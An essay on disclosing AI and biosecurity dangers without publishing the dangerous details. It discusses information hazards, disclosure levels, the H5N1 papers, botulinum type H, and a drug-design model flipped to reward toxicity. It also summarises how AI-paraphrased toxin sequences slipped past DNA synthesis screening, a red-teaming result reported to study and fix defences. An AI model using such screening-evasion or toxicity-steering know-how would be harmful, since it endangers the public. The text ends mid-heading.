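# Warning about AI risks without publishing the dangerous details

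## What can be said about a danger without explaining how to cause it

Abstracted disclosure is the practice of telling people that a danger exists, or how large it is, without explaining how to cause it. Computer security researchers do this when they announce a flaw in a program but withhold the method of exploiting it until the maker has a fix ready. Biologists, cryptographers and nuclear scientists have their own customs, mostly more secretive. The practice matters in artificial intelligence because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, in areas where the ability could cause serious harm, such as biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. Some of the results are alarming, and publishing them in full could show people how to cause that harm.

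The people who build an AI system usually learn of its dangers first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what others could do with that knowledge. A government that hears of a new ability in biology or hacking can ask its national security experts to propose further tests or controls. A rival developer can revise its safety rules, customer checks and emergency plans. Independent specialists can advise officials on risks in fields the officials know poorly. These responses are lost if the employee or company that knows of the danger stays silent.

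*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that fuller reporting earns public trust and lets other researchers replicate and compare studies, but may also raise awareness of how someone could misuse AI. It proposes three reporting tiers as a compromise. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also thought that without some legal safe harbour for those who report, the people who know most may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

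### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He set aside the harm done by lies and mistakes.

Bostrom then sorted the hazards by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration alone is enough. Once one country had exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knew that it could be done. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that may already be available in a library.

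In Bostrom's account of the attention hazard, an adversary looking for an effective way to do harm faces a "vast search task" because there are countless options. Defenders shorten that search when they debate their worst weakness in public, and the more closely they focus on it, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

Removing every number, name and step from a document that describes a danger eliminates the data hazard. The remaining text still reveals that the thing can be done (the idea hazard) and singles it out from the thousands of things an adversary might have tried (the attention hazard). Eliminating either of these requires deleting that text too. Even deletion can be dangerous, since an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in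 the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The Google researcher Craig Gidney has described other ways secrets leak, in connection with Google's hidden quantum circuits.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Anyone deciding whether to issue a warning needs at least a rough idea of these things.

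### Five levels of abstraction

Suppose an AI system under test finds a way to open a widely sold electronic door lock. The company that ran the test could announce this at any of five levels of detail. Four people read the news: a woman who has the lock on her front door, a consumer products regulator, a university researcher, and a burglar.

At the first level, the company discloses only that a risk exists, by saying that AI can now defeat some electronic locks. The owner learns that she may have a problem, but not whether her own door is affected. The regulator has a reason to contact the company, the researcher has a topic to study, and the burglar learns that electronic locks may be worth trying to defeat.

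The second level is to report that the system crossed a threshold or that a trend is rising. For example, the result may have passed the line at which the company's own rules require extra safeguards, or each of the last three models may have opened more locks than the one before. This helps the regulator most, because the consequences of crossing a threshold are set in advance and a trend gives a rough date to plan for. The owner learns that waiting will make things worse. The researcher can extrapolate the trend but has nothing to check it against. The burglar learns mainly that next year's tools will be better.

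The third level is a measurement with a comparison. Once the system had found its method, it opened nine out of ten copies of this model of lock, while five professional locksmiths, each given the same equipment and a month, opened none. The locksmiths' result is the human baseline, which is the score of people with stated expertise on the same test. Without it, the system's success could mean either that the system is very able or that the lock is very bad. The owner now knows that her lock is the affected one. The regulator can compare the lock with other products and defend a recall, and the researcher can criticise the test or run a similar one. The burglar learns that a reliable method exists for this lock and that someone with ordinary skill will not find it.

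The fourth level names the class of method, for example, that the weakness is in the lock's wireless link. This may help the owner a good deal if she can switch the link off. The regulator can question every other manufacturer that buys the same part. The researcher learns where to look, but so does the burglar.

The fifth level gives full reproduction details, with the equipment, the steps and their order. The researcher can then confirm the claim and test a repair, and the regulator has proof that would stand up in a dispute. The owner learns nothing new that she can use, while the burglar only has to follow the instructions.

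*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a comparable scale for outside reviews of AI companies. Its four levels are no public information, a statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. A statement that a review took place gives the public less information than any of the five announcements about the lock, because people can't learn from it whether the reviewers found anything.

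### What the burglar saves

Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps show how much each level gives away. Suppose there are 100 conceivable routes into a lock. With probability p, exactly one works, and otherwise none does. The burglar takes a day to try each route, tries them in random order without repeats, and after 100 failures moves on to another make of lock with the same odds.

If a working route exists, it is equally likely to turn up on any day from the first to the hundredth, so the average is 50.5 days. If none exists, the burglar wastes 100 days. For every lock that gives way there are, on average, (1 − p)/p that do not, and so

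days per success = 50.5 + 100 × (1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.05 there are 19 wasted searches for every success, and the burglar needs about 1,950 days in total, more than five years. Giving up on a lock halfway would not help, because each failure makes the remaining routes on that lock slightly more promising than the routes on a fresh one. Once the burglar knows that this lock can be opened, the wasted searches disappear and the total falls to about 50 days. It falls to 5.5 days if the company also names a class of 10 routes, and to one day if it gives the full method.

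Knowing only that the lock can be opened saves the burglar 1,900 days. Knowing the right ten routes to try saves another 45 days, and having the actual recipe saves another four and a half. Yet people who handle dangerous information tend to guard the recipe most closely and treat the fact that a method exists as safe to mention.

They may still be right, depending on p. If the burglar had already thought it 90% likely that the lock had a weakness, the search would have taken about 62 days per success, and learning of the weakness for certwould only have cut that to 50. The two cases differ in what Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker gets the knowledge without any help from the publication. The attacker may discover it alone or hear it from other attackers. Another research group may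 also be about to publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept that as an excuse. They argue that a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt, since otherwise every group could excuse its own decision by pointing to the others.

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that a malicious person could have done the same. Once everyone knew what such a model could do, withholding the files gave less protection than it seemed to.

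A vaguer warning still helps the burglar, but less. If the company says that one of the four best-selling locks has a weakness but doesn't say which, the burglar has 400 routes to try and needs about 200 days on average, instead of the 50 it would take if the lock were named. But the owners can't tell whose lock is weak. Each has a one in four chance of having it, and three in four will worry or spend money for nothing.

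A serious gap in the model is that it treats all burglars alike. Shevlane and Dafoe point to a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain the most from a publication because they are capable enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. An expert may need no help. For a novice, who may be unable to try even one route, the last step, from 5.5 days to one, matters far more than the count of days suggests, because only the recipe makes up for missing skill. That is a good reason to keep guarding recipes even where revealing that a route exists is the larger leak by the model's count.

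AI lowers the price of each day of the burglar's work. In July 2026 a researcher used a model to find a serious flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. The search took a little over 10 hours of model time and cost roughly $25, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. If we count that search as one day's work and assume a hired specialist charges $1,000 a day, AI cuts the price of the day from $1,000 to roughly $25.

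| What the burglar knows | Days per success | Specialist at $1,000 a day | AI at $25 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and p = 0.05 | 1,950 | $1,950,000 | $49,000 |
| Nothing, and p = 0.9 | 62 | $62,000 | $1,500 |
| A way in exists | 50 | $50,000 | $1,300 |
| The class of 10 routes | 5.5 | $5,500 | $140 |
| The full method | 1 | $1,000 | $25 |

Suppose the goods behind the door are worth $5,000. A burglar who has to hire a specialist profits only with the full method, so a company does no harm by publishing everything short of it. At AI prices, the same burglar profits as soon as the company confirms that a way in exists. If p is 0.9, the burglar would have searched anyway, at a cost of $1,500, so withholding the confirmation protects nobody. Copies of a model can also work in parallel, so a hundred of them would get through the hundred routes in ten hours, although each copy would need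 its own lock to work on if the lock is physical.

An incident from October 2026 gives some idea of how this works in practice. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same critical weakness in it on the same day, August 11, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The companies involved kept quiet while PHP's developers worked on a fix. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, attributes this to how quickly current AI models can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack.

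Two PHP vulnerabilities stayed secret for ten weeks. On October 20, the day before the patch was released, a forum user posted their catalogue numbers, a claimed severity, the affected versions and a warning that attackers could take over servers, but not the method. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, describes how defenders acted on this limited information. The EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to patch immediately, and the EU team advised those that could not to consider taking exposed applications off public networks. Many sites were taken offline as a precaution.

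Attackers seem to have gained less from the post. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the leak, so the leak cannot explain them. The article dates the start of mass activity to just after the repair, which revealed a good deal about the flaw because anyone could compare the old code with the new. It is hard to tell how much the leak contributed to the later attempts, and the single day between leak and repair is too short to show what would have happened if people had known for months that the flaw existed. The coincidence of August 11 suggests that p was high for anyone with comparable tools. But Calif was working in a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI models that the company otherwise restricts, so p was presumably lower for an ordinary criminal.

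### Blackwell's comparison of reports

Omitting details can also make a report less useful to defenders. The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is more useful than another for every possible user. Suppose somebody could produce a short report from a long one alone, by deleting, rounding or blurring. Then the short report is never more useful than the long one, to any reader, for any decision, because a reader who has the long report can always make the same changes and act as if the short one had arrived. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result for "every Bayesian decision maker", meaning anyone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability and acts on them.

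A report with details removed is never more useful than the full report, but it can be equally useful, and abstracted disclosure relies on this. Suppose the owner expects to lose $4,000 to thieves if her lock can be opened, and a new lock costs $400. While she thinks the chance is 5%, her expected loss is $200, so she keeps the old lock. When the company confirms that a method works on her lock, her expected loss rises to $4,000 and she replaces it. Knowing the class of method or the recipe would not change her decision, so the short report is as useful to her as the long one, while being much less useful to a burglar.

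The theorem's converse also holds. If one report is at least as useful as another to every reader, the second must be a blurred version of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 only for the case of two possible states of the world, and QuantEcon gives the general form. Many pairs of reports therefore can't be ranked, because neither is a blurred version of the other. The five levels can be ranked only if each announcement keeps what the more abstract ones contained. A company that names the class of method but omits the measured score has not published more than a company that gives only the score, since a researcher would prefer the class and a regulator weighing a recall might well prefer the score.

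An unreliable source can also blur a warning, even when no details are deleted. Imagine an overcautious company that issues the same warning about every lock with a weakness and about half of the locks without one. An owner who started at 5% should now put the chance of a weakness at about 9.5%. Her expected loss is $381, still below the price of a new lock, so she does nothing. But the warning helps the burglar, whose search shortens from 1,950 days to about 1,000. This is the best argument for the second and third levels over the first. A threshold fixed in advance, or a score beside a human baseline, gives the owner and the regulator grounds for believing the warning and still leaves the burglar all 100 routes to search.

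Blackwell's result covers only a single reader and assumes that reading takes no effort. A public report reaches both the owner and the burglar, so publishing it can leave the owner worse off, even though the information could only have helped her if she alone had received it. Readers also get tired, and some who would never finish the 200-page version will act on a one-page warning.

### Whether and how

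A warning can leave out the method for causing a danger when defenders only need to know that the danger exists to decide what to do, while attackers would need to know the method. A general warning isn't enough if defenders also need to know the method to fix the problem.

Real hotel locks fit the first half of the test well. In 2022, researchers found a weakness in the Saflok range and privately told the manufacturer, dormakaba, whose engineers needed the details to fix it. *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms* reports that more than three million locks in 131 countries were affected. The repair was slow because every lock needed an update or replacement and every hotel had to reissue its keycards. In March 2024, while that work continued, the researchers gave the public limited information. A hotel manager needs little else to decide whether to hurry the upgrade. This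 is a small example of tiered access, which means giving readers different amounts of detail depending on their need and trustworthiness.

The WordPress flaw of July 2026 required a similar approach in much less time. Searchlight Cyber, the company that found it, warned its own customers first. Two days later, as soon as WordPress had released a repair, it published an advisory and an online tool that let site owners check whether their sites were vulnerable without learning how the attack worked. The company held back its full account so that defenders could patch over the weekend, and released it only after other people had publicly reproduced the attack. Millions of sites were still vulnerable after the repair came out, and many of their owners did not use the little extra time that withholding the method gave them.

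All this is fairly easy with software. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically over the internet. They caution AI researchers against adopting the habits of computer security on the assumption that every danger can be patched. Their counterexample is a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. A researcher published the details in 2003, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. By the test above, building managers needed to know whether the weakness was real but could do nothing with the method. An abstract warning would have given them almost everything useful, provided they believed it, but that is a lot to assume when the remedy is to replace every lock in the building.

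The test can also fail because of the attacker. If a skilled attacker can search easily but had not thought to look, their decision also depends on whether the weakness exists, so even the barest announcement gives away most of what matters. The only protection against such an attacker is to tell the defenders first. An announcement does the most good when attackers already suspect the weakness and owners do not. In the burglar's case, it saves him 11 days but also prompts the owner to call a locksmith.

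PHP's developers had faced the second half of the test long before the leak, when one of them noticed the first signs of the weakness in 2024. The team could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out. Because a suspicion wasn't enough to put the repair ahead of other work, it stalled and restarted for months, a delay that the PHP Foundation now calls a structural failure. When the reports of August 2026 established that attacks were possible, everyone working on security at the Foundation made the repair their top priority. The developers only had to know that the danger was real to make that decision. They did need the details to write the repair, but the finders could share those privately because the developers were a small, known group.

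Some of the repairs the developers considered would have required changes to many third-party extensions, which the team thought impossible to coordinate. Those repairs would have been equally hard to make quietly. Each extension author would have had to learn something about the flaw, and with so many people informed, the method would have been nearly public before the first server was safe.

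## Biology and chemistry papers published with methods or data removed

Scientific journals normally expect papers to include enough detail for others to repeat the work. Biologists and chemists who want to warn of a danger without explaining how to cause it have to leave some of that detail out, and few have done so. Those who did usually found it easier to decide what to remove than to get the removed material to the people who needed it.

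### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it have died. By 2011, two research teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's results to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to Nature.

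The US government had paid for both studies, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice before they were published. The board is a panel of outside experts who hold security clearances but cannot block a paper. In December 2011 it recommended redacting the papers, so that the journals would print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was unanimous, and its members called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the board had read manuscripts on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and favoured open publication, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

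The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including the members' explanation. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals. The members thought that publishing the basic result would alert governments to prepare for the same change in nature, but that publishing the methods as well would do more harm than good.

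In the lock example, the basic result corresponds to the news that a way in exists, which saved the burglar more days than anything else. The board chose to disclose that result, though it was hardly a secret by then. *Science* had already reported on the two studies on December 2, in an article cited by the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for US legislators. It was too late to prevent the idea hazard, so redaction could protect only the methods.

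Redacting the two H5N1 papers may have given little protection. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including people directly involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They noted that the methods were already widely used and that knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted details without difficulty. Redaction might still have hindered less skilled people, but the Congressional Research Service points out that repeating the work would have taken further knowledge and skill even with the published methods. Redaction would therefore have stopped only a fairly small group of attackers, those who could have used the full text but not managed without it.

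The defenders needed the details more. A laboratory that tests samples from sick birds can't watch for dangerous genetic changes unless it knows which they are, and a paper with only the conclusions would not have listed them. The Geneva participants also thought the full results might help with vaccines. But Kawaoka himself thought looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for particular genetic changes. Some members of the NSABB later argued that surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread, and that a list of changes made in a laboratory might distract from the ones that mattered in nature.

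### Why nobody could deliver the full text

In December 2011 the US government said it was setting up a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journal *Science* made its cooperation depend on this and, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), wanted a written, transparent plan covering every responsible scientist who asked for the information as part of their work.

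Participants at the Geneva meeting said such a plan would have to define a legitimate need, decide which organisation would judge requests, and find a secure way to send the details to laboratories around the world. They also asked whether the details would stay confidential once so many people had them. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year, four recipients will keep the secret for the year with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, and a hundred with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Monitoring flu takes many laboratories in many countries, so a scheme wide enough to be useful would probably have leaked. The participants concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results.

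Withholding the methods also made it legally harder to share them with other scientists, because of export control laws. These laws restrict the export of technology that could serve as a weapon, and they cover information as well as equipment. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to hold back their methods, they lost the exemption and could no longer speak freely to colleagues abroad. When the NSABB met again in March 2012, the foreign experts who attended needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments to read the revised papers. They were given paper copies, which they had to return.

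At that meeting the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's in full after some scientific clarifications. The official findings give mainly scientific reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers did not contain enough information to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and one of the authors had explained that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. New field data suggested that the details would help surveillance. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's data could soon lead directly to misuse.

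Two members of the board gave reporters another reason. Michael Imperiale told NPR, in a report carried by WRVO, that officials had ruled out any system for sharing the papers with only some people, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ken Berns told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to run such a system. The NSABB said more mildly that the government had not yet identified a mechanism and was still looking. These accounts can all be true. The board had come to think the papers less dangerous, but it had also lost the option it preferred in December, and we can't tell from its vote what it would have done if that option had remained. In the same findings, the board urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly, because papers that did need one would probably arrive soon.

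Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, 2012. Fouchier had to wait because the Dutch government's export controls, which remained in force, prevented him from sending Science his revised version. Science published the paper on June 22, six months after the board's first recommendation. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* describes the scope of the exemption for basic research as contentious in both Europe and the United States.

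US policy afterwards focused on reviewing risky experiments before funding them, when no manuscript yet exists. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) traces a series of rules that require officials to conduct these reviews. Disputes over finished papers remained rare. According to a statement to the National Academies, the government had sent only six manuscripts to the NSABB in more than a decade.

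In November 2012 the board also set out four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify limits on publication: the work produces a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and someone intending misuse would need little further information and only ordinary skills and equipment. A paper need not have all four, and the board admitted that each requires judgement. The state of countermeasures is particularly easy to misjudge, because the people who test them need access to the material that everyone is trying to protect.

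### A toxin that existing medicine could stop

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Until 2013 scientists recognised seven types, and the US government stockpiled antitoxin against all of them. That October, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, found in a sample from a sick baby. They said no available antitoxin could neutralise it.

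GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that Arnon asked the Journal of Infectious Diseases to leave out the toxin's gene sequence because he feared it could provide a recipe for a weapon. The editors agreed and waived their usual rule that authors deposit such sequences in a public database. Arnon's team had consulted several federal agencies, and Medical Xpress (2013) quotes him as saying that their advice on the risks of publishing the sequence was clear. Branswell reports in Scientific American that the editors meant to add the sequence to the scientific record once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier, who had been involved in similar disputes, wondered why the team had not waited until then to publish anything.

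Other botulism researchers objected that they could not check the claim. The California laboratory had withheld both the bacterial strain and the sequence, so nobody else could make the toxin and test a medicine against it. Eric Johnson, who had studied the bacterium for 30 years, questioned in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) whether the toxin was a new type.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually received the strain. Its scientists and a group at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in cultures of nerve cells, and the standard antitoxin in the national stockpile blocked it completely. When the researchers compared the toxin's genes with those of known types, they found that it was a natural hybrid. In Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, Robert Tauxe of the CDC compares the toxin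 to a Swiss Army knife. The scissors, which do the damage, resembled those of one known type, but the handle, which the immune system recognises, was very similar to another's, so antibodies against that second type worked.

The CDC's Susan Maslanka told the news service CIDRAP that the California team might have got a different result because it used an older military antitoxin that could have been weaker, though she called this a guess. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. So the California team had seen a real difference, but it was wrong to conclude that no available antitoxin would work.

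No published study corrected that mistake for 20 months, from October 2013 to June 2015. Withholding the sequence probably caused less of the delay than the critics' complaint suggests, because the decisive test required the toxin itself, and for that the CDC needed the strain. Connecticut Public reports that the CDC waited two years for it. If so, the wait began well before the paper appeared, because the CDC already had early results by December 2014. Other laboratories found the answer quickly once they had the strain.

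Withholding the sequence still did some harm. Any specialist who saw it would have recognized the familiar part of the toxin, which would have suggested which antitoxin to try first. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, argued in a commentary alongside the CDC study that other botulism laboratories could have received the sequence under confidentiality agreements, and that it would have helped them greatly. Instead, as CIDRAP quotes him, "the genome sequence had to be re-determined". He also thought the strain should have been shared sooner, perhaps before the first papers appeared.

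Keim did not object to redaction itself, and he praised the California team for spotting the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the toxin's sequence. The department said that it rarely discovers anything important to national security and that, with no immediate threat, it chose to proceed carefully. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the sequence from the public, since a delay would have been very useful if the toxin really had resisted every antitoxin. But it is a poor reason for keeping the strain from the federal laboratory best placed to test whether the toxin did.

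The journal planned to withhold the sequence until there was an antitoxin against the new type, but nobody would have a reason to develop one if an existing antitoxin already worked. The plan therefore assumed that no existing antitoxin worked, which was the claim that most needed checking. In the end the plan did not matter, because scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the announcement. They knew that the CDC had already neutralised the toxin in early tests, which in Maslanka's view made the sequence less risky to release.

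Keim concluded from this that a third party with no stake in the research could hold sensitive data and pass it to qualified scientists, or that a sunset clause could require the data's holders to release it after a set date.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Both flu teams had made a virus and the California team had found a toxin, but in the next case researchers only designed molecules on a computer. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to a 2021 conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. The company looked for drugs using a generative AI model that proposed new molecules and scored them, with lower scores for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues wondered what would happen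 if the scoring rewarded toxicity instead.

The model produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The team described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in drug research, notes that the team withheld the operational detail and that nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. One member of the team, Cédric Invernizzi, worked at Spiez Laboratory, so specialists in defence against chemical weapons knew of the result from the start.

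The headline figure of forty thousand molecules in six hours, almost two a second, measures how fast the computer worked. It doesn't show how many of the molecules would really be poisonous, how many a chemist could make, or how long a chemist would have taken to think of comparable ones without the model. By the standards of the five levels in the lock example, the paper gave a measurement without the comparison a reader needs to interpret it.

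It also gave away the class of method. With the lock, naming the class of method revealed more than stating the idea, but here the two were nearly the same. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the danger lies in how easily a model built for medicine can be turned to harmful use, whether or not the particular molecules were toxic. If so, what the authors published matters more than what they withheld.

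Whether that did any harm depends on who had already thought of it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper as a wake-up call to drug companies that had not considered how someone might misuse their technology. But if the idea was new to those companies, it may have been new to some attackers as well. von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) criticizes the paper, calling the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and adding that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. On that view, a list of new ones helps an attacker very little, because finding them is not the main difficulty.

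These criticisms conflict, because publishing the idea can't have done much damage if the threat is as slight as von Csefalvay believes, and withholding the molecules gave little protection if the idea is as powerful as the authors feared. The paper seems easiest to defend on the narrower ground that it was more useful to drug companies than to capable attackers. Anyone able to build a model that steers away from toxicity has already trained it to recognise toxicity, and would hardly need a paper to think of steering the other way. The people running drug companies had more to learn, since many of them would not have considered that their own software could be misused like this. People without the skill to build such a model did learn something from the paper, but they are also the least likely to be able to make a dangerous chemical. This reasoning suggests that the warning probably did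 more good than harm, but nobody has measured what attackers learned from the paper.

The companies had no simple fix once they recognized the risk. Later research has looked at the models' training data. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) tests a way of adding noise to the sensitive part of a chemical dataset, so that a model trained on it predicts poorly there and well elsewhere. This applies Blackwell's blurring to one part of the data. Everyone gets the same blurred version, including toxicologists with a good reason to study that part.

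### A hole in DNA screening

People who want to make a protein designed on a computer usually order the corresponding DNA from a company. Many of these companies screen each order with software that looks for resemblance to known toxins and dangerous microbes. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested that software with the biochemist David Baker. They used AI to rewrite the code for a known toxin, as one might paraphrase a sentence, and sent the results to four DNA companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the paper at a workshop that October and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

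The researchers took the advice and went to the people who could repair the software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger study that followed. The researchers used open-source AI tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The systems missed thousands of them. The developers then wrote and installed patches, after which the systems caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to keep their harmful function.

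That last figure covers only the variants that the researchers selected, using computer predictions, as most likely to work. They did not make the proteins to test those predictions, so the selection may include harmless variants and leave out dangerous ones. Making the proteins would have shown which variants work, but it would also have created the danger that the study was about.

Microsoft's first technical report is dated October 27, 2023, and the paper in Science appeared 23 months later, on October 2, 2025. A companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, had already made the weakness and the effort to repair it public as a preprint in December 2024. The handful of software developers who most needed the details had received them long before that, and the group was probably small enough to keep a secret. Although the danger was biological, the weakness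 was in software, so the defenders could install a repair before the public heard of the problem, which Fouchier and Kawaoka's readers could not do.

Publication raised the same difficulty as before. Other makers of screening software needed the data to test their systems, and other scientists needed it to check the results. It would also have helped an attacker, especially the data on variants that still pass screening. By 2025, unlike in 2012, an organisation was ready to control access to the data. This was the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative had launched in February 2024 as an independent body based in Geneva (NTI, 2024).

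Horvitz set out the terms in a post for Microsoft when the paper appeared. IBBIS sorts the withheld material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries, the middle holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the software that produced the variants. Scientists who want any of it must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate researcher with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The journal Science accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. The terms also allow IBBIS to declassify material when appropriate, and they provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

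This is close to what Keim had asked for ten years earlier, with two differences. He wanted a third party with no stake in the research, and Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the paper, works for IBBIS. The conflict seems mild, since Keim mainly worried that scientists would use secrecy to hold back their competitors, and IBBIS does not compete with the laboratories that apply to it. The second difference, between a sunset clause and declassification, may matter more. A sunset clause releases data on a fixed date unless somebody argues for delay, whereas declassification happens only if somebody argues for release. A committee may face a scandal if it releases something too early, but will probably hear nothing if it releases it too late. The botulinum case suggests that data can stay withheld long after they should have been released. A yearly count of requests granted, refused and still waiting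 would be the best evidence of whether IBBIS avoids such delays.

The tiers cannot control everything an attacker might use. The design tools in the study were open-source, so a capable person could generate new variants without asking IBBIS for the old ones. That person still wouldn't know which new variants pass the screen, which is a good reason to guard the test results more closely than the general method. An attacker could also avoid the screen altogether. James Diggans, another of the paper's authors, notes in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that people with their own equipment for making DNA face no gatekeeper, and he would like its makers to check their customers.

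NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes extending tiered access from data to design tools. It would sort the tools by risk, set criteria for legitimate users and have providers verify who is requesting access. This would be much more work than IBBIS has in controlling access to the materials of one study, where a committee can consider each request on its merits. A popular design tool may have thousands of users, most of whom will want an answer the same day. The scheme could not cover tools that anyone can already download, because their makers cannot take back the copies.

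## Publishing scores and keeping the test questions

The bird flu and botulism researchers wrote down dangerous details and then had to decide what to cut. In a capability evaluation, the evaluators make most of that decision before anyone writes a report. Specialists write questions whose answers could help someone do harm, a model answers them, and a grader marks the answers. The evaluators then publish the percentage of correct answers and keep the questions private.

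A percentage score reveals very little biology. A test of 322 questions has only 323 possible scores, so a score carries at most log₂ 323, or about 8.3, bits of information. A computer typically uses 8 bits to store one letter, so a score is far too small to describe a laboratory method. But a ranking of scores shows which model gives the most correct answers, and that would be useful to a person looking for help with a weapon, especially if anyone can download the model.

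A score alone is easy to misread, so most of the work of reporting an evaluation is explaining what the score means.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

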